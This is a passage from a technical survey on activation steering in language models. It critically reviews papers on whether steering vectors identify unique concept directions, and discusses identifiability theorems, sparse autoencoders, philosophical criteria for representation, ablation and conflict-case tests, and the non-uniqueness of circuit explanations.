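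The wider spread is an unwanted side effect, but the steered activations may not be unnatural. Even without steering, the model's predictions became more spread out for about 300 tokens when the numbers in the list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to one of 700. So although the straight line leaves the curve for one family of inputs, it may stay within the natural distribution by passing near activations that the model produces when it is uncertain.

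In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages, then did the same for the model's output probabilities. They then replaced the activation with points between one answer and another, along either a straight line or the activation curve.

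Along the curve, probability moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent. To measure this, the researchers compared each steered output p with the nearest natural output q, using the distance

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

and added up the distances along the path. If q puts all its probability on Tuesday and p splits it evenly between Tuesday and Saturday, the distance is about 0.35. The first two columns of figures below give the totals, and lower is more natural.

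| Task | Output distance, straight line | Output distance, curve | Fit to natural activations, straight line | Fit to natural activations, optimised path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

This shows that natural activations lead to fairly natural outputs, but quite different activations might produce the same outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a path through natural outputs and using optimisation to find activations that would produce it. The last two columns give the R² for how well the resulting path fitted the curve of natural activations, where 1 is a perfect fit. The optimised paths came much closer to the curve than straight lines did, although the fit for ages was modest.

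The reverse experiment provides evidence about whether outputs can identify an internal state. If unnatural activations had worked just as well and been just as easy to find, we would not expect the optimisation to return to the curve. The result suggests that the outputs and the natural activations share a structure, which a single successful steering vector can't show.

However, the search covered only the 32 dimensions along which natural activations vary most, and excluded the other 4,064, where most unnatural solutions would be. Even within the 32, the weekday outputs supply only seven independent numbers (the probabilities of seven days and "other", which add up to 1). To first order, this leaves at least 25 dimensions undetermined, so the path also depends on how the optimisation works. The R² also does not measure departures from the natural path in directions where that path hardly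 varies. The experiment therefore supports a link between outputs and natural activations within a small subspace, but does not show that each sequence of outputs has a unique internal path.

The method also needs a concept whose values have a known order, and in these tasks the values are the possible answers. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), a follow-up from the same month, removes part of this requirement by learning the surface of natural activations from unlabeled data. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and other abstract traits to future work, so it is still unknown whether such traits have a curve that steering could follow.

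## Assumptions under which one direction can be recovered

An experimenter can sometimes narrow many equivalent steering vectors down to one by making assumptions about the concepts behind the activations. In an early version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath proposed four such assumptions: independent concepts, sparse steering vectors, data from several environments, and consistency across layers. The latest version omits this proposition. The assumptions give the experimenter a reason to prefer one of two vectors that have the same effect on the output, but they don't change how the model responds to either.

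### Independent factors

Suppose that formality and politeness vary from text to text in amounts z₁ and z₂, and that the activation is

h = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂

The experimenter sees many activations but knows neither the amounts nor the two directions. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and Gaussian (they follow bell curves) with variance 1, the directions can't be recovered. To see why, define s₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which rotates the two factors by 45 degrees. The same activation is then

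h = [(v₁ + v₂)/√2] s₁ + [(v₁ − v₂)/√2] s₂

The new factors are also independent and Gaussian with variance 1. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on distance from the origin, and rotation doesn't change that distance. The two mixtures therefore fit the data exactly as well as v₁ and v₂ do, and so does any other rotation of v₁ and v₂.

Now suppose that each factor is either 1 or −1, with equal probability.

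| z₁ | z₂ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | √2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −√2 |
| −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

The rotated factors are uncorrelated but no longer independent, since s₂ must be 0 whenever s₁ is √2. An experimenter who assumes independence can therefore reject the rotation. Independent component analysis (ICA) does this by finding the least Gaussian projections. In the example, the average fourth power is 1 for the true factors, 2 for the rotated ones and 3 for a Gaussian. In general, ICA recovers the directions, apart from their order and scale, if the factors are independent, at most one of them is Gaussian, and their directions are linearly independent.

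Language models probably don't meet these conditions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that concepts such as formality and politeness may be correlated. Without independence, we can replace z₁ with z̃₁ = z₁ + az₂ for any number a and write

h = v₁z̃₁ + (v₂ − av₁)z₂

which fits the data equally well. (The paper expands this expression incorrectly, but its point stands.) An experimenter could write prompts that combine the two traits in balanced proportions, but that requires knowing both traits for every prompt, and then an ordinary difference of means already separates them. ICA also looks only at activations, so it may find a factor that later layers ignore.

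### Sparse steering vectors

A vector is sparse if most of its entries are zero. Suppose a model has two outputs, h₁ − h₂ and h₂ − h₃, so that adding (1, 1, 1) changes neither. If a steering vector raises the first output by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, it must be (1 + β, β, β) for some β. Only β = 0 gives a vector with a single nonzero entry. An experimenter who assumes the steering vector is sparse can therefore recover (1, 0, 0), even though the model has a null space.

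Assuming sparsity doesn't always single out one direction. If the only output is h₁ + h₂, then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are equally sparse and have the same effect. For vectors with at most s nonzero entries, the solution is guaranteed to be unique only if the null space contains no nonzero vector with 2s or fewer nonzero entries, because two such solutions can differ in up to 2s entries.

Venkatesh and Kurapath use a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires all sparse vectors of equal length to have effects of similar size on the output. With the constant they use, the largest effect can be at most about 1.55 times the smallest. They acknowledge that a language model's Jacobian won't automatically satisfy this condition.

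It is harder to decide which coordinates the vector should be sparse in. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but turns a sparse vector into a dense one. Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors kept most of their effect after losing at least 85% of their entries, which shows that sparse vectors can steer a model, but not that the direction the model uses is sparse.

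### Several environments

Data from several environments can remove confounds that vary between them. The correctness vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) from the earlier example share only their correctness component, because confidence was correlated with correct answers in the first set and with wrong answers in the second.

Invariant risk minimisation generalises this idea. It looks for features of the activation for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. A classifier that relied on confidence would need a positive weight in the first set and a negative weight in the second, so the method would discard confidence. It can't discard a confound that accompanies the concept in every environment.

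Venkatesh and Kurapath note that even in ideal conditions, the method recovers the factors only up to an invertible transformation. For example, it might return the sum and difference of formality and politeness instead of the two traits.

Another problem with their recipe for turning a feature into a steering vector is that adding the vector to the activation may change other concepts. The recipe uses the feature's gradient, which is the direction for reading a concept.

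### Consistency across layers

The fourth assumption is that a real concept direction at one layer should turn into the corresponding direction at the next. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that this would expose null-space vectors, because a vector with no effect at one layer will generally turn into one that has an effect at the next.

To first order, this is impossible. Let W be the Jacobian of the layer in between. By the chain rule, J_ℓ = J_(ℓ+1)W, so if J_ℓv₀ = 0, then J_(ℓ+1)(Wv₀) = 0 as well. If a change has no effect on the output, its continuation in the next layer has none either. (The paper calls W "the weight matrix connecting layers", but a transformer layer has no single matrix of this kind.)

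Consistency doesn't remove confounds either. If a layer is linear with weight matrix W, the difference of means after it is exactly W times the difference of means before it, whatever the two sets of texts contain, so a vector that mixes correctness with confidence would pass the test.

### Sparse changes between texts

It is more plausible that two texts differ in only a few concepts than that a vector has only a few nonzero entries. Two product descriptions, for example, might differ in colour and texture but not in shape. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses the sparsity of these differences to find concept directions without labels.

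Their method takes pairs of texts in which several unknown concepts differ. Let δᶜ list how much each concept changes within a pair, and let δᶻ be the difference between the two activations. The researchers assume that δᶻ = Aδᶜ, where each column of A is the direction of one concept. They train an encoder r to turn δᶻ into a list of changes and a decoder q to turn the list back into δᶻ:

minimise the average of ‖δᶻ − q(r(δᶻ))‖², keeping the average number of nonzero entries in r(δᶻ) at or below β

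In practice, training limits the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is easier to optimise. Each column of the trained decoder is a candidate steering vector.

Without the limit, the columns could be any mixtures of the true directions that span the same space, so each vector might change every concept. The limit helps because mixtures usually need more nonzero entries. Suppose that a third of the pairs differ only in language (direction a₁), a third only in gender (direction a₂), and a third in both.

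| What differs | Entries needed with a₁ and a₂ | Entries needed with a₁ + a₂ and a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | 1 | 2 |
| Gender only | 1 | 1 |
| Both, by different amounts | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.67 |

A β of 1.33 rules out the mixed directions. But if language and gender always changed by the same amount when they changed together, the mixed directions would need only one entry in the third row. The averages would then be equal, and the method couldn't distinguish the two solutions.

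Joshi and colleagues prove that the decoder recovers the true directions, apart from order and scale, under these conditions:

- The activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent, so there are no more of them than the activation has dimensions.
- The observed changes span all possible combinations of these concepts.
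- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed include changes to every other varying concept.
- The sizes of the changes follow a continuous distribution.
- The decoder has one column per varying concept, and β equals the true average number of changes.

Concepts that never change within a pair cancel out, so the model can have more concepts than dimensions, as long as few enough of them vary in the data. The continuity condition is harder to accept for concepts like language, where a change from English to French may always be about the same size.

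### How well the recovered directions match known concepts

The researchers tested the method mainly on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. They scored it by how closely the learned dimensions correlated with known concept labels, where 1 is a perfect match. The table compares the method with GemmaScope, a published set of sparse autoencoders, and with linear probes trained on the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
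|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts, both may change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one changes at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The first four datasets are small and partly synthetic. The method has its largest advantage on the one where each pair changes a single concept, which is also the easiest case for a method that works with differences. On refusal, the method is no better than GemmaScope within the margin of error, and the labelled probe does much better than either. The guarantee therefore seems to have little practical value for refusal, perhaps because its assumptions fail there.

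The directions did transfer well in one test. A vector for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. In another test, a gender vector produced more female pronouns than GemmaScope's did at low steering strengths. But the researchers added this vector at the last layer, where it could directly raise the probability of words such as "she", so the pronoun counts are weak evidence of how the model represents gender.

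Joshi and colleagues argue that better identification leads to better steering, and the two usually rose together across methods. But when they gave the autoencoder more dimensions than there were concepts, steering accuracy improved while the identification score dropped substantially. Evidently, a vector can steer well even when the method hasn't identified the whole set of directions.

### Sparse autoencoder features are not unique

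Because ordinary sparse autoencoders use as few dictionary entries as possible for each activation, they can favour directions that mix concepts. Suppose that 80% of texts are both formal and polite, the other 20% are only formal, and each trait always has strength 1. A dictionary with separate directions for formality and politeness needs 1.8 entries per text on average. A dictionary with one direction for "formal and polite" and another for "formal" needs only 1. The second dictionary is sparser, but it has no direction for politeness alone. A larger dictionary could include directions for formality, politeness and their combination, so the learned features can depend on the dictionary's size.

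Classical theorems guarantee a unique dictionary, but they typically require its directions to be nearly uncorrelated. Joshi and colleagues consider this unrealistic for concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness. They also cite a proof that the simple encoders in standard sparse autoencoders can't always find the sparsest description, even when the right dictionary is recoverable.

Their experiments provide some indirect evidence of non-uniqueness. On the biographies, three kinds of sparse autoencoder they trained scored 0.57, 0.77 and 0.78. If all three had found the same features apart from order and scale, their scores would have been equal. The first kind's score also had a standard deviation of 0.23, presumably across training runs. However, the sparse shift autoencoder's standard deviation was 0.21 on the same data, so a uniqueness theorem doesn't guarantee stable results in practice.

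### What next-token predictions determine

Other theorems concern how much two models must have in common if they make the same predictions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) studies the same final step as Park and colleagues, with f(x) denoting the final activation on text x and g(y) the vector of token y.

Choose a reference token y₀ and let g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). The log-odds of y against y₀ are then f(x)ᵀg₀(y). A 2021 theorem by Roeder and colleagues, which Marconato and colleagues restate, assumes that both the final activations and the vectors g₀(y) span all d dimensions. If another model with d dimensions makes identical predictions, then its final activations f̃(x) satisfy

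f(x) = Mf̃(x)

for one invertible matrix M and every text x. To see why, pick d tokens whose vectors g₀(y) are linearly independent, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix G. Let G̃ contain the other model's vectors for the same tokens. Both models give the same log-odds, so Gᵀf(x) = G̃ᵀf̃(x). Multiplying by the inverse of Gᵀ gives the result, with M = (Gᵀ)⁻¹G̃ᵀ.

Under the same assumption, the final activation has no null space, because any nonzero change to it alters the log-odds of at least one token. Marconato and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't need the assumption and allows the models to have different numbers of dimensions. In that version, the linear relation holds only for the parts of the activations that affect predictions, and the other parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

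The theorem still doesn't identify a direction for politeness, because the matrix M maps every vector in one model to a counterpart in the other, and the theorem doesn't specify which one represents politeness. M also doesn't preserve the angles between directions.

However, Marconato and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, a model's answer to "Is the text written in English?" may be linearly readable from its activation before the question is given. Such a property can therefore follow from what a model predicts, and need not be an accident of training.

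Real models never make exactly the same predictions, and nearly identical predictions guarantee much less than identical ones. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose predictions are close in KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, but whose final activations are very different. KL divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens, so large differences in those tokens' logits can barely affect it. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) compares the logits instead, but it also covers only the final layer.

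*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends approximate results to arbitrary layers, up to rigid transformations. These transformations preserve distances and angles but include rotations, so the results still don't determine which direction corresponds to which concept. A theorem that connects activations with concepts needs assumptions about how text is generated. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate text, and examines how far next-token prediction can recover them.

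### Recovering a known direction

In a real model, no one knows the true direction for a concept, so it's hard to check whether a method has found it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) therefore uses artificially generated activations. Each one is the sum of a known target direction and a few of many other directions that act as noise. The directions can overlap, and they must when there are more of them than dimensions, which is called superposition.

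The researchers computed a difference of means v and measured its cosine with the target direction. They then looked for a statistic that would predict this cosine without using the target direction. The best was the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ‖v‖² / T

where T is the total variance of the activations within the two classes. Its rank correlation with the cosine was 0.91. The directional agreement of the individual differences did almost as well, at 0.90. The amount of overlap between the directions had almost no correlation with either statistic.

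SNR also predicted how well steering worked in six real models, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.82 across 38 datasets. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that steering works to the extent that v matches the true direction.

However, the artificial test mostly measures sampling error. If the noise averages out equally in both classes, v is the target direction times some number, plus a random error with a squared length of about T/n, where n is the number of examples per class. In high dimensions this error is nearly perpendicular to the target, which gives

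cos² ≈ 1 − T/(n‖v‖²) = 1 − 1/(n × SNR)

With 100 examples per class, an SNR of 0.02 therefore implies a cosine of about 0.71, and an SNR of 0.1 implies about 0.95. We'd expect a strong correlation from this formula.

With a confound, a higher SNR no longer means that v is closer to the true direction. Suppose v should be (1, 0), but every positive example also differs by 3 along the second coordinate. Then v is (1, 3), and its squared length rises from 1 to 10. The variance within each class hasn't changed, so SNR becomes ten times as high, while the cosine with the true direction falls from 1 to 0.32. A high SNR in a real model is therefore good evidence that the experimenter has enough examples, but not that v represents the intended concept.

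### The cylindrical hypothesis and its negative result

Some researchers argue that part of the uncertainty can't be removed. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* defines an "axis" as the difference between the activations of a text and those of a version that expresses the target concept. According to the paper's main theorem, an experimenter who knows only the axis and the steering vector can't reliably predict whether the part of the vector perpendicular to the axis will help or hinder steering.

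The argument starts from the assumptions that each concept has a fixed direction and that there are more concepts than dimensions. These assumptions do imply that the same axis can arise from different combinations of concepts. For example, if three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, an axis of (1, 1) could come from the first two together or from the third alone.

The next step contains an error. Let p be the perpendicular part of the target concept's contribution to the axis. All the contributions add up to the axis, which has no perpendicular part, so the other concepts' perpendicular parts must add up to −p. If w is the perpendicular part of the steering vector, the proof measures its net effect as the target's share minus everyone else's:

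wᵀp − wᵀ(−p) = 2wᵀp

The proof needs one case where the other concepts' combined part is shorter than p and another where it is longer, but the combined part is always exactly as long as p.

The sign of the effect depends only on the angle between w and p. Since the target concept has a fixed direction, p can reverse only if the target's contribution to the axis becomes negative. That would be strange, because the axis leads to a text that expresses the target concept. An experimenter who doesn't know the target's direction still can't predict the effect, but this uncertainty is part of the original identification problem.

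The paper also doesn't assume that concepts change sparsely. In the example above, an experimenter who prefers the explanation with the fewest concepts would choose the third concept alone. Sparsity can't always determine which explanation is correct, but having more concepts than dimensions doesn't by itself rule out recovery.

The experimental evidence for the cylinder is modest. The researchers optimised 20 steering vectors of different lengths for each text and found that three directions explained 95% of their variation, with the first explaining 79%. But every vector started along the same line, so we'd expect one direction to dominate. Moving along the axis changed the average loss by 6.05, compared with 0.51 for changing direction within the perpendicular plane. The second figure is still larger than the 0.07 for a randomly chosen plane, and averaging may hide stronger effects on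 particular texts.

In another test, shrinking the perpendicular part made the target concept appear later and the text break down later. This might be only because the steering vector became shorter. A comparison with the vector's total length held fixed would show whether the perpendicular part has a distinct role.

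## Tests for calling a direction a representation

The conditions in identifiability theorems are hard to check in a language model, so researchers usually rely on experiments to argue that a direction is a representation. Which experiments matter depends on what something must do to count as a representation, which philosophers of cognitive science have long debated. Some of them have recently used their answers to develop measurements for language models.

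### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
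- Misrepresentation: an activation can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

An experimenter can test for information by training a probe and checking it on new examples. To test for use, Harding proposes changing the activation h to an h′ that makes the probe less certain about the property. If the probe g outputs probabilities, this means

H(g(h′)) > H(g(h))

where H is the entropy, which is highest when every answer is equally likely. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before. The inequality should hold for every probe that could plausibly resemble the way later layers decode the property, since no one knows exactly how they do it. In practice, the experimenter trains several probes and treats them as a sample.

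If the model uses the information, removing it should make the output worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. Removing the information about grammatical number should move these towards 50% each. If the model switched to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the intervention would have changed the output without showing that the model uses grammatical number.

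The test for misrepresentation checks whether changing a suspected wrong representation corrects the model's mistake. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher thinks this is because the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, moving the activation towards "noun" should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. A vector that makes the answer "grammatical" more likely after any sentence would pass this test too, so the researcher should also try the vector on sentences that really are ungrammatical.

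### Looser and stricter standards

The least demanding view requires only that an internal state carry information about what it represents. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) observes that nothing in particular would then stop language models from representing the world. But this requirement is so easy to meet that a model would represent everything anyone could work out from its input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the activations of models such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Processing a sentence can't add information about the property, and none is lost if different sentences always produce different activations.

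A single direction can pass the information test almost as easily. If the component along v is slightly different for every sentence, a powerful enough decoder can identify the sentence from that number alone. The test is therefore useful only with a simple decoder, such as a single threshold on the component.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who calls it "an utterly vacuous outlook" to count every causal step as a representation. Yetman presents four conditions as jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He takes no position on whether these conditions are necessary.

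Yetman drops Harding's misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because representing something wrongly should explain failure, but Yetman replies that an inaccurate representation can lead to success and an accurate one to failure. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly works perfectly for a driver who stays on them, and an accurate map reliably misleads someone who reads it upside down. He also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. The same map explains how its owner gets from the station to the shopping centre and anywhere else in the city. If he is right, a direction that affects only multiple-choice answers is a doubtful representation of honesty.

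Beliefs have to meet further conditions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four, each of which a model can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- Coherence: they respect logic and survive rephrasing, so a model that accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" also accepts "the dog is to the left of the cup".
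- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works for cities, numbers and people.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in a role suited to belief, when it produces text.

No single condition is enough. Accuracy can't distinguish "true" from "true and easy to verify online" on statements researchers can check, and coherence can't single out truth because many other properties are coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement, since a truth direction that changed from topic to topic would help little in reading beliefs on new topics. They consider a misrepresentation requirement redundant for belief, because anything that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly.

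### Five directions, four tests

A toy model shows how directions with different roles can pass the same tests. In this model, p is 1 for polite texts and 0 for rude ones, f is 1 for formal texts and 0 for informal ones, and the activation h is (p, p, 0, f). Three later components read h₁, h₃ and h₄ respectively, and together produce a politeness score of 2h₁ + 2h₃ + h₄. In the contrast examples, all the polite texts are formal and all the rude ones are informal.

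| Direction | Adding it raises the score by | Ablating it on a polite, formal text lowers the score by | Separates the contrast examples | Follows politeness when formality disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | No | No |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The model represents politeness with h₁. Of the other three numbers, h₂ is a copy of h₁ that the model doesn't use, h₃ is constant on ordinary text, and h₄ represents formality. The direction (0, 1, 1, 0) still passes all four tests, because h₂ tracks politeness and changing h₃ changes the score. Ablating this direction turns (1, 1, 0, 1) into (1, 0.5, −0.5, 1), which no text produces, and the negative h₃ lowers the score.

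The problem is that adding (0, 1, 1, 0) raises the score through the later component that reads h₃, one of the hidden pathways described earlier, whereas politeness in ordinary text raises it through the component that reads h₁.

### Random vectors and changes in strength

Comparing v with random vectors of the same length rules out the possibility that adding any vector of that length would change the behaviour. This is a weak test, because few random vectors affect any particular behaviour much. In the invented model, the test would exclude only (0, 1, 0, 0).

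Varying the steering strength is a more informative test. If the direction v controls a behaviour, increasing its coefficient should strengthen the behaviour and making it negative should weaken it, whereas if v merely disrupts the model, both signs may have the same effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested this on open-ended replies from four models, using 24 prompts for each behaviour. Another model, which was given no information about how the replies had been steered, scored them from 0 to 4.

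| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) followed the expected order. For hallucination, steering in either direction made the replies slightly worse, which looks more like disruption than control. The experiment used steering strengths chosen on multiple-choice questions, where most vectors had worked as intended, so success in that format doesn't guarantee control over free text. However, the researcher didn't check the scores against human judgments.

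An effect that grows with steering strength does not show how the vector works. A vector that raises the probability of certain output words also has more effect at higher strength, and so do the dormant and formality directions in the invented model.

### Ablation with realistic values

Directional ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, but zero may be an unusual value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found an example with individual MLP neurons. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and zeroing the same group also reduced the preference on rephrased and new questions.

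Setting the neurons to zero removed a constant signal that the model needed, so the effect of doing so is not good evidence that the neurons store the answers. There was no sign that it removed anything about a particular city. The neurons' values were nearly the same on every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12 when their size was about 2.5. When Yavuz replaced them with values from other capital questions, the model's preference barely changed.

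The same can happen with a direction. If the component along r is about 5 on every text, ablation subtracts 5 from all of them, whatever they are about. A better experiment replaces the component with a realistic value c:

h′ = h − r rᵀh + c r

Here c comes from another text. If r represents politeness, taking c from an equally polite text should change the reply little, and taking it from a rude text should make the reply ruder.

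Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the network responds to it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the birds' song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption partly reflects the shock to other circuits. In language models, later attention heads sometimes compensate for ablated ones, which makes the ablated heads look less important than they are. So a large effect doesn't show what a component normally does, and the model may still use a component whose ablation has little effect.

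### Natural variation and conflict cases

The best check against dormant directions is to record the activation's component along v on ordinary prompts, without steering, and test whether it predicts how the model then behaves. It also has to predict this better than obvious features of the prompt do. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' experiment with conflicting instructions, the difference of means was only barely better at predicting behavior than those features.

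Comparing the sizes of the score changes makes this test stricter. In the invented model, going from rude to polite with formality held fixed raises the score by 2. It also changes the component along (0, 1, 1, 0) by as much as adding half of that vector would. But adding half of the vector raises the score by only 1, so this direction can't account for the whole natural change. Adding the matching amount of (1, 0, 0, 0) raises the score by the full 2.

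The two figures can still match by coincidence. If the component that reads h₃ were twice as sensitive, (0, 1, 1, 0) would also pass the test. A difference of means passes too easily because, in a linear model, adding it reproduces the entire average change between the two sets of texts, including any effect of confounds. A mismatch may only mean that the model spreads the concept over several directions.

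Conflict cases are inputs that have only one of two properties that usually go together, like the low-probability correct answers in the answer-basin experiments. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a simple case from their earlier work. Probes for truth were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to 40–60% once the researchers added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences, so the probes had not learned to detect whether a sentence was true.

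A conflict case rules out only the rival it was built to test, and some rivals are almost impossible to separate from the concept. Harding suggests that when no input or intervention can separate two properties, there may be no fact about which one the model represents, in which case more data wouldn't help.

### Effects on other behaviours

A vector labelled "politeness" shouldn't also make the model worse at arithmetic. Researchers sometimes judge this specificity from the cosine similarity between steering vectors, assuming that perpendicular vectors have separate effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested this assumption by steering towards one behaviour and measuring another. It did this for every ordered pair of seven behaviours, at seven depths in four models, for a total of 1,176 measurements.

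The cosine similarity between two vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.290 with the measured cross-effect. For absolute values, the correlation was 0.042, practically zero. Cosine similarity therefore only weakly predicts whether steering towards one behaviour raises or lowers another, and barely predicts by how much.

Adding the vector for one behaviour can change another behaviour even when the two behaviours' vectors are perpendicular, because the vector for a behaviour may differ from the direction that the behaviour responds to. For small pushes, adding vᵢ changes behaviour j by gⱼᵀvᵢ, where gⱼ contains the rates at which behaviour j changes with each number in the activation. The cosine between vᵢ and vⱼ may not predict this change, since vⱼ may be quite unlike gⱼ. Suppose that the politeness vector is (1, 0) and the sycophancy vector is (0, 1), but sycophancy responds to h₁ + h₂.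 The vectors are perpendicular, yet adding either one raises sycophancy by the same amount.

The measured cross-effects were mostly small. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged about 0.036 in the layers around 42% of the way through the model and at most 0.016 at other depths. The effects on general abilities were more worrying. Steering strengths were chosen to keep losses on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that wasn't one of the three, fell by an average of 10.24 points. The fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 settings.

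Some side effects are consistent with a direction being a representation. If a model represents honesty, changing that representation should probably affect sycophancy too. The experimenter therefore needs to predict which other behaviours should change before steering the model, or almost any pattern of side effects will seem to fit the claim that the direction is a representation.

### Other methods and later components

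If several extraction methods give similar vectors, the result doesn't depend on one method. But methods applied to the same contrast examples share the same confounds, so the experimenter should vary the examples as well as the method. Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret, because vectors with low cosine similarity can still work through similar connections, as Cheng and colleagues found for refusal vectors.

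Tracing which later components respond to a vector is harder, but it addresses the central question of whether the model uses the direction. The most useful comparison is between the components that produce the steering effect and those that produce the same behaviour on ordinary text. If a refusal vector works through attention heads that are also active when the model refuses a harmful request without steering, the vector is much less likely to be acting through a hidden pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

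Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which means that a component affects the behaviour, from causal role, which is what the component does. They recommend stating in advance what the component is thought to do and predicting where its effects should appear and what should stay unchanged. For example, if certain heads read a harmfulness direction and make the model refuse, replacing the activation's component along that direction should change the outputs of those heads and the opening words of the reply, but not the model's ability to identify what the request was about. A vector that scrambles the request might also cause refusals, but it would fail this test because it would impair that ability.

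### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Strict causal tests can still leave many explanations standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check almost every possibility. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute it, including

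(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers searched a network with six hidden neurons and found 85 circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly without the rest. On average, 535.8 ways of assigning logic gates to a circuit's neurons were consistent with the neurons' activations, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of the network in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A group of neurons matched a step only if it behaved exactly as the algorithm predicted when the researchers replaced the group's activations with those from another input. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

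The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. In a network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

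XOR is an unusually weak constraint, because it has only four possible inputs apart from the noise the researchers added. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which might rule out many more explanations, but it also has far more neurons. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation, as measured by sparsity, didn't single one out in their experiments either.

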